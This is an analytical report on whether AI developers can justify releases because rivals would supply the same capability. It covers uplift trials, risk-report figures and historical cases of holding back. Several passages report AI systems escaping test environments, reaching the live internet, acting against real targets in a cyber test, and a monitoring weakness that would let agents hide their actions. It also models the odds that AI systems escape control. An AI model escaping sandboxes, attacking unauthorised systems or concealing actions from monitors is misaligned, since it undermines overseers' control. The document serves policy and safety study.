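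A company first has to establish that the other model has crossed the danger threshold, which is hard even with its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. A competitor has less evidence, because developers' public claims may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Informed outsiders also disagree about models' capabilities. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger at rud.is described the open model GLM-5.3 as about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. A month earlier, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills.

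The second step is to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, which is hard for an outsider. Companies keep some safeguards secret, different methods can protect equally well, and a model's answers may not reveal all the measures behind them. Anthropic's own experience suggests how unreliable an outsider's estimate could be. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology requests were off for the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the filters off. Anthropic itself took eleven months to notice, because the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the recording of what they would have caught. It later reviewed the saved conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

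Finally, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk, which requires deciding how large an increase is meaningful. Even if it is 80% likely to be right at each step, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. Its errors may also be biased, since commercial pressure gives it reasons to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

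Companies could make the first two steps easier by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. This would help most when the rival is willing to cooperate, but a rival that a company cites as careless may refuse.

### When a second unguarded model helps an attacker

The third step would remain uncertain even with perfect information about the rival. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that total risk stays the same only under certain conditions, and they examine three of them.

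For the argument to hold, attackers have to know that the rival's model can help them. Many may try a famous chatbot and never hear of a more capable but obscure one. Attackers also need to be able to switch with little effort or expense. Switching is often easy between two chatbots, but harder when the alternative is an open model that they have to install and run on expensive hardware. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable.

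They think the third condition, that using two models together gives no extra help, is unlikely to hold. One model might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code, so a person with both could do more than a person with only one.

These conditions determine a displacement rate. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, 70% of them know about the rival's unguarded model, and 80% of those can use it. The rival is already helping 56 people (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), so the displacement rate is 0.56. If a second company drops its safeguards and all 100 people can use its model, it helps 44 people who had no help before.

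Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with one model, 3% with both, and never without a model. Before the second company's decision, the expected number of successful attacks is 56 × 0.02 = 1.12. Afterwards it is 44 × 0.02 + 56 × 0.03 = 2.56, more than twice as many. Even if everyone had already been using the rival's model, the second model would raise the expected number from 2 to 3.

The figures are invented, but they show which facts a company would need. A test comparing the two models on dangerous tasks would help estimate the success rates, but not how many attackers know about the rival's model or can run it.

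### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents add up across companies, as in the example of the careless laboratories. If a second company removes its protections, it endangers its own users without making its rival's users any safer.

A second risky model also adds to the chance that a model will escape its developers' control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping. With two independent models, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, nearly double. The risk could be higher still if escaped systems exchanged code or reinforced one another's behaviour.

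According to rud.is, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with several models, giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two. We can't rank the two models from these totals without knowing how often AISI ran each. But neither model's actions prevented any of the other's, so the harms from the two would add up.

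Williams and colleagues also warn about legal liability. A company that recognises a danger, installs a safeguard and then removes it because of a competitor would struggle to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. It also could not rely on showing that another model would have caused the same harm, because courts sometimes relax the but-for test, as in *Fairchild*.

### How companies have used the argument

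OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the clearest case of a developer using a comparison with rivals to support a decision. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little to existing open models. But it could also argue that gpt-oss was below its own fixed limit, because the versions trained to be dangerous did no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold for biology and cyber. OpenAI therefore didn't need its April 2025 clause, which was about safeguards for models above that threshold.

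Anthropic had a chance to test its clause with Claude Opus 4. It adopted the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that the model required them, and later wrote that it had done so alone and at reasonable cost. This suggests that the displacement argument is less tempting when the cost of a safeguard is reasonable. It is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a safeguard delayed it by many months or drove away most of its customers.

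Anthropic's largest use of the argument so far was to change its safety policy. The 2024 clause would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation each time it lowered a safeguard because of a rival. In version 3.0, Anthropic cited the possibility of careless rivals as a reason to give up the unconditional commitment in advance.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models up to 15 July. It assesses four threats:

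| Threat | Previous rating | August 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low, since revised to low | Low |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Automated AI research | Low | Low, with less confidence than before |

These are ratings of absolute risk. Anthropic raised the first rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". It kept the higher rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic revised the second rating after discovering that the biology filters had been off for its contractors.

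A "low" risk can still mean a good deal of expected harm. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed review by thezvi, sets out how Anthropic estimated the danger from new biological weapons. The company put the chance that a given hostile group would try to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon or accidentally release it at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce.

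The top of that range, equivalent to about 0.2% a year, is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so a 0.2% chance would mean tens of billions. thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and would lean towards "medium" for the misalignment risk. METR also questioned Anthropic's risk assessment methods but agreed that the risk was low.

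Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons between the two reports. In February the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" hostile groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new definition. The change relaxed the threshold in one respect but widened it in another, to include weapons only as destructive as COVID-19. A developer that can redefine its own thresholds has less need to cite its competitors.

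thezvi credits Anthropic with considering marginal risk as well as absolute risk. With all four absolute ratings at "low", though, the case for continuing did not have to rest on what rivals were doing. Anthropic decided not to release its strongest internal model, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was not slowing development more broadly.

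### Whether the benefits would happen anyway

The August report also discusses how Anthropic may increase the risk from its rivals. Other developers train their models on Claude's answers without permission, use Claude in their own research, and learn from Anthropic's discoveries. Anthropic's success also attracts investment to the whole industry.

To the extent that rivals do more harm by copying Anthropic's models, the displacement rate for those models is negative. Going ahead then adds to the harm rivals do, whereas the usual argument assumes that holding back would add to it. If a model does 100 points of harm and leads rivals to do another 20, the rate is −0.2 and the net harm of going ahead is 120 points. Anthropic tries to reduce this effect by hiding or rewriting parts of its models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to copy, but it admits that these defences are not yet very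 robust against deliberate attempts to get round them.

Anthropic weighed these risks against the benefits of being a leading developer. These included its controlled release of Mythos Preview to people who could fix software flaws, its alignment research, its support for laws such as SB 53, and its refusal to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweighed the risks. thezvi saw some merit in several of these claims, but pointed out that Anthropic could hardly be objective about them.

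If Anthropic subtracts the harm that rivals would cause anyway, it also has to subtract the good they would do. Suppose its models do 100 points of harm and 80 points of good, and rivals would supply 90% of both. If Anthropic subtracts only the rivals' harm, it counts 10 points of harm against 80 of good, and going ahead looks very beneficial. If it also subtracts the rivals' good, only 8 points of good remain, so going ahead does slightly more harm than good.

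If competitors would have caused the same percentage of a project's harms as of its benefits, and that percentage is less than 100%, the displacement argument can shrink the project's net effect but can't turn a harmful project into a beneficial one. Anthropic therefore has to show that its benefits are harder to replace than its harms. That is plausible for a safeguard or safety discovery that no competitor would have produced, but less plausible for ordinary commercial uses, such as writing software, which competitors' models can also do.

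## Trials that measure what a model adds to existing tools

A developer that defends a release by saying its model adds little risk needs a measure of how much the model helps people. Test scores are easy to collect, but they only show what a model can answer. Uplift studies measure what people can do with those answers by comparing how well they do a task with and without an AI model.

### How an uplift study works

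Researchers assign volunteers to groups at random, so that differences in talent tend to even out as the groups get larger. Everyone attempts the same task under the same time limit. One group can use the AI model, and the comparison group can use only the other tools the researchers allow. Ideally, graders score the work without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. When the subject is dangerous, researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills, or ask for written plans that nobody carries out.

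What a study measures depends on its comparison group. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with a search engine, 30% with a rival's AI model and 32% with a new model. The new model's developer could truthfully report that it raised the success rate by 22 percentage points compared with the search engine, or by only 2 compared with the rival model.

A virology test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Mythos 5 scored 0.56, about two and a half times the human experts' average of 0.22 but no better than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which had scored 0.57.

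The size of a study also matters, because small studies often have low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that exists, and can miss even large effects. A 95% confidence interval gives roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If that range includes both no help and a great deal of help, a finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence that the model is harmless.

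### The early studies of planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND in which researchers played attackers. The 12 main teams, of three people each, were split across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and experts scored its viability from 1 to 9.

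Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and none of the plans was good enough to carry out. The 0.22-point difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). The published statistics give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would have been more than a fifth of the internet-only average, so the study could easily have missed a useful amount of help.

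The teams' abilities seem to have mattered more than AI access. An extra team skilled at bypassing models' safeguards received the highest score of any team, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. One of the two models refused many questions, so the result reflects the safeguards of 2023 as well as the models' knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported a larger study of GPT-4. Half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. In each group, some participants had only the internet and the others also had GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for the accuracy of written answers, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it. Among students, the difference was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically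 significant.

OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. With about 25 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the typical person with the model outscores about four in five people without it. The experts also used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may have come from that version rather than from their own training.

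### Written plans and laboratory work

Anthropic ran a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined that July.

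Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who ran a larger study discussed below, describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable but criticise the trials for their very small groups. With groups of that size, the typical person with Claude would have to outscore about nine in ten of the people without it for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference in such a small trial is therefore a reason for concern, but finding none is weaker reassurance, because the trial could easily miss a smaller effect.

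Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards without being sure that it needed them was not unusual. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

A plan that works on paper may still fail in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on basic tasks related to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

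The main measure was whether people completed a sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes effects ranging from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

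The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the easiest of the three tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, designed after the trial, estimated that AI access made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

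Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had at most half an hour per question.

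The two studies used many of the same models, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks. The lowest plausible effect on the computer tasks, 2.63, nearly equals the highest plausible effect on the laboratory tasks. A developer that reported only written tests could overstate how much its model would help a novice in a laboratory. But laboratory results for mid-2025 models can't show that the much stronger models of late 2026 help as little.

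Anthropic's newer trials have not settled the question, because they are also small. In one trial of Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift but did not give its size or an uncertainty interval. In a biological trial, five teams of three rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, although every plan they produced had critical gaps. The system card describes no comparison group for that trial, so the ratings give the teams' opinions of the uplift without measuring it.

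In another exercise, six teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three teams included plant disease specialists or other experts in the field, and three had only general biologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise. That may be right, but a random ranking would put general teams in the top two places one time in five.

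### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss compared it mainly with rival AI models in biology, and OpenAI cited the results in its decision to release the weights. Twelve biologists took one of the tests to set a human benchmark, but nobody did a task with a model's help, so it was not an uplift study. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the study's two questions. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could retrain the model until it reached OpenAI's "High" danger threshold. The second, about marginal risk, was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

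Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build an equivalent model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI kept the retrained versions private.

The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests, and lower on the other three. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss, like o3, was below the High threshold.

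The comparison with open rivals varied more across tests than the phrase "minimal marginal risk" suggests. The biology version was about level with Kimi K2 on one test and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on another. On a third, its differences from all three rivals were within the margin of error. On the fourth, which tested the ability to work out why an experiment had failed, gpt-oss was significantly better than its rivals even before the extra training. That result would matter more than the average to an attacker stuck on that kind of problem.

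Wallace and colleagues gave their own model, gpt-oss, the extra training but tested its rivals without it. This strengthens the case for release. If the same training would have raised a rival's score by 5 points, a measured lead of 4 points for gpt-oss would really be a deficit of 1. The researchers expected most differences in set-up to favour their model, so the true gap was probably smaller than the measured one. They couldn't be sure, because some models may be easier to retrain than others.

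For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and every model scored zero in the simulated computer networks unless it received hints. These results are good evidence that gpt-oss was not very dangerous for hacking in 2025. They don't show whether other open models would have given hackers the same help, because OpenAI didn't test those models on hacking. Its case on hacking therefore relied on the absolute level of risk, while its case on biology also used a comparison with other open models.

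The study also leaves out how people would use the models. Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, though they acknowledged that ease of use or the rate of false answers might matter. They didn't measure whether attackers would know about Kimi K2 or could run it, two of the conditions that Williams and colleagues identified. They also didn't set a threshold in advance for a significant lead, so OpenAI had to judge the size of the gap after seeing it.

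Models can also differ little from each other when all of them are highly capable. Zhang points out that on the test of practical biological knowledge, the best open and closed models all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues themselves advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### What each comparison can show

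| What the comparison group or model is | What the study measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People with internet search | What AI adds to information that people could already find | RAND, OpenAI's GPT-4 study, Hong and colleagues |
| The best AI models of 2023 | How much more dangerous AI has become since then | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons |
| The developer's previous model | What the upgrade adds | Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview |
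| Open models from rivals | How far the new model exceeds what anyone can download | gpt-oss in biology |
| People with everything except the new model | What users would lose if the developer held back | None of the studies above |

Most trials with human participants use internet search as the baseline. Anthropic explained that it compared Claude with the internet because a model's usefulness should be judged against the most easily accessible alternative. That was a fair description of the internet in early 2023, but by 2025 a person who couldn't use Claude could open another chatbot just as easily as a search engine.

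A trial that measures what a model adds to existing tools can make the "someone else will do it anyway" argument unnecessary, but it can't prove it. If the model adds nothing to internet search, its developer has no need to mention competitors. If it adds a great deal, the trial doesn't show how much of that help a competitor would supply.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has the same limitation. Its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a model that crosses the threshold might add a lot to what is already available today, or almost nothing.

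Another difficulty is that participants in the two large studies of novices could use models from several companies, so the results measure what the industry's models together add to internet search. The published comparison doesn't show whether the AI group in Hong and colleagues' study would have done just as well or noticeably worse if Claude had been blocked and the other models left available.

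### A trial that would test displacement

A direct test would need four groups, all working on the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The success rates here are invented.

| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet search | 10% |
| Internet search and the new model | 32% |
| Internet search and every other available model | 30% |
| Internet search, every other available model and the new model | 34% |

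The new model adds 22 points for people who have no other AI, but only 4 for people who can use its rivals. The other 18 points would be available without it, so the displacement rate is 18 ÷ 22, or about 0.82. An ordinary uplift study would compare only people who have no AI with people who have just the new model, and would report the 22 points.

The researchers should let participants choose a rival and set it up themselves. They could give everyone the same budget, leave the rivals' normal safeguards on, and let people look for help as an attacker would. If many never found a suitable open model or couldn't get one to run, the displacement rate would fall. If the researchers supplied a working copy, the trial would measure only whether the rival was capable enough.

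Such a trial would have to be very large. Researchers need about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 32%, but about 2,100 per group for the difference between 30% and 34%. A trial with 50 per group would miss that 4-point increase about 93% of the time, and the developer could then report that its model made no significant difference.

To prevent this, the researchers could set a limit in advance, such as 5 points, and accept the displacement claim only if the whole confidence interval fell below it. Even if the new model added nothing, they would need roughly 1,300 people per group for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. They would need fewer if they scored partial progress or had each person attempt different tasks with different tools, as ten participants did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. An outside body should choose the rivals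 and the limit, since a developer could get a more favourable result by adjusting either.

The result would also go out of date quickly. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. Researchers could repeat the trial every few months with new participants and the latest rival models. They could then estimate the original model's lead time from the date when participants without it first did as well as those with it. At release, a developer would still have to forecast that date, because no trial can include a model that a rival hasn't built yet.

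## What happened when developers held back or released

Earlier cases offer a rough check on a developer's prediction that "someone else will." In a few of them, scientists or companies held something back, and we know who matched it, how long that took, and whether anyone used the delay.

### Two laboratories and one bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin independently altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That December, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

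If Fouchier alone had withdrawn his paper, Kawaoka's would still have shown that such a virus was possible. The lead time was close to zero, so this case supports the displacement argument about as strongly as any historical case could. But the US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both groups and could have turned down both projects, just as a regulator can close all ten mines in her territory.

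The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to share the details only with selected scientists. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May, about four and a half months after the board's request, and Fouchier's appeared in June, about six months after it. Meanwhile, 39 influenza researchers had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, a pause that ended up lasting a year. The US government had also written new rules for reviewing dangerous research it funds.

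In May 2013 a Chinese group reported hybrid flu viruses that spread between guinea pigs. The group could have read both papers by then, so the date doesn't show how long a third laboratory would have needed without them.

### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published a paper and the smallest version immediately, then larger versions in May and August.

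Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. They defended the release partly with the displacement argument, since they thought many other people could do the same. The copy appeared just over six months after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI released the original in November.

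Gokaslan and Cohen worked from OpenAI's paper, which described the model's size and the kind of text it was trained on and, most importantly, showed that the approach worked. Six months is therefore the time it took to copy a published idea. Without the paper, others would probably have needed longer, though several large laboratories were already training similar models.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, could have been the first to release a public copy of GPT-2. In June 2019 he announced that he had trained a model of the same size and would publish it at the start of July. He was the "someone else" that the argument predicts, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. His model turned out to be weaker than GPT-2, so he gave up less than he had thought. His restraint delayed a public copy by about seven weeks, until people who disagreed with his decision finished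 theirs, which broadly fits Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse.

OpenAI spent the nine months studying the risks with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the largest model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The GPT-2 case is therefore better evidence of how fast people can copy a model than of how much harm a delay prevents.

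### Who matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check that it was unlikely to damage the company's systems. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave about 50 organisations access for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restricted release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later. Britain's AISI found that it was about as skilled at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally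 available.

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so the model was coming whatever Anthropic decided. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took the result as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. AISI also thinks that cyber skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a developer that keeps improving its general models will end up with one that is good at hacking, even without intending to.

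But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, which OpenAI could monitor and withdraw. An attacker who wanted an equivalent model without that oversight had to wait for one with open weights, and the length of the wait depends on what counts as equivalent. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement. Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack once in ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two best models succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

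One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, although a real company might notice the failed attempts. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks on a harder test, which required models to turn known browser flaws into attacks that take over a computer. The most capable American models completed 20 on average.

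Z.ai came closer in August with GLM-5.3. In the company's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models it was tested against at finding known flaws but trailed them at exploiting flaws. In October, the research group Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, according to its *Open-weight models*. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so by that measure no open model had matched Mythos Preview after six months.

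### What defenders did with the months

Anthropic and its partners used the model to look for flaws in important software, and by 22 May they had found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical, or over 200 a day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that the slow part was now the human work of verifying each flaw, telling the software's maintainers and writing a fix. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations to join, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

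Finding a flaw does not protect users until someone fixes it, and publishing a fix before users receive it can help attackers by showing them where to look. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who uses a head start to write thousands of fixes therefore also has to get them installed quickly.

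Anthropic's example may have had some effect on Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen noted that Z.ai's announcement used language similar to Project Glasswing's. They quoted an expert who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay open weights before. Two weeks is very little time to repair software, and similar wording doesn't prove influence. But the displacement argument depends on rivals ignoring restraint, and Z.ai seems to have copied a little of Anthropic's.

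### A model that Anthropic kept for itself

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which the company considered a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the improvement was smaller than the leap to Mythos Preview in April.

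Anthropic's decision to withhold Model 2 is a poor example of restraint. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them. Its staff were using the model heavily to write code and generate training data. Withholding it did prevent some harm, because outsiders couldn't misuse it or train their own models on its answers, but may also have helped Anthropic build the next model sooner.

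Nobody can say when a rival matched it either, because nobody outside Anthropic could test it. Every estimate of a lead has the same problem. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its own staff had been using a version for six weeks, and OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it. Either company could therefore have had a lead longer than the 16 days between the two announcements.

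### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back twice in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, though it acknowledged that other research continued. It also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

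Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios thought this might put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. OpenAI later wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The other pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that the agents found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet, and that OpenAI then closed these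 routes.

Other companies benefited too, because the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was dangerous, but they released no new version until OpenAI told them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had kept training during those 11 days would not have found this flaw. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

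It is very hard to tell whether competitors gained ground. The best models have recently been improving by one or two points a month on Epoch AI's general index of ability, so 11 days of progress amounts to less than a point. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 on the index, with an uncertainty interval more than ten points wide. Nobody could detect an 11-day delay that way, which also means that a competitor couldn't have gained much from it. The August pause and the slower release of Astra probably set OpenAI back more, but no outsider knows its original timetable.

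Pausing may even have helped OpenAI keep staff. In the two-developer game in the discussion of racing, a company that holds back alone is assumed to lose staff. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

The "someone else will do it anyway" argument had little bearing on either decision. OpenAI worried that its own models would escape, and a careless rival would not have made that less likely.

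### Too few cases, and too famous

In three of these cases, a developer had a capability that others could try to match and outsiders could compare. Someone matched it each time, within about six months if a hosted rival counts. Three cases are too few to show that matching is usually this quick. Even if only 37% of withheld capabilities were matched that quickly, all three would be matched about one time in twenty. This calculation also treats the cases as a random sample, which they are not.

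People remember a withheld result when it was impressive and several groups were chasing it, and those are the results that others match soonest. A scientist who quietly drops a dangerous project, and whose idea nobody else has for ten years, leaves no record to count. The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how fast replacements arrive. (There could be some bias in the other direction, if companies announce their restraint mainly when they are well ahead.)

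There is also no control group, so nobody can test whether copies would have come sooner or later if OpenAI had kept quiet about GPT-2 in 2019, or if Mythos Preview had gone on general sale in 2026. In the flu and GPT-2 cases, the people holding back ended the delay themselves, so the record doesn't show how long it could have lasted.

### How far behind the open models are

Measurements of the lag between closed and open-weight models draw on many more releases than these cases do. The usual method is to take an open model's score and find the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method to estimate a lag of 3.4 months for the open model GLM-5.2, because its score equalled GPT-5.4's. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which implies a lag of about six months,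 and similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, which implies about four months.

| Who measured it, and when | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
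| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

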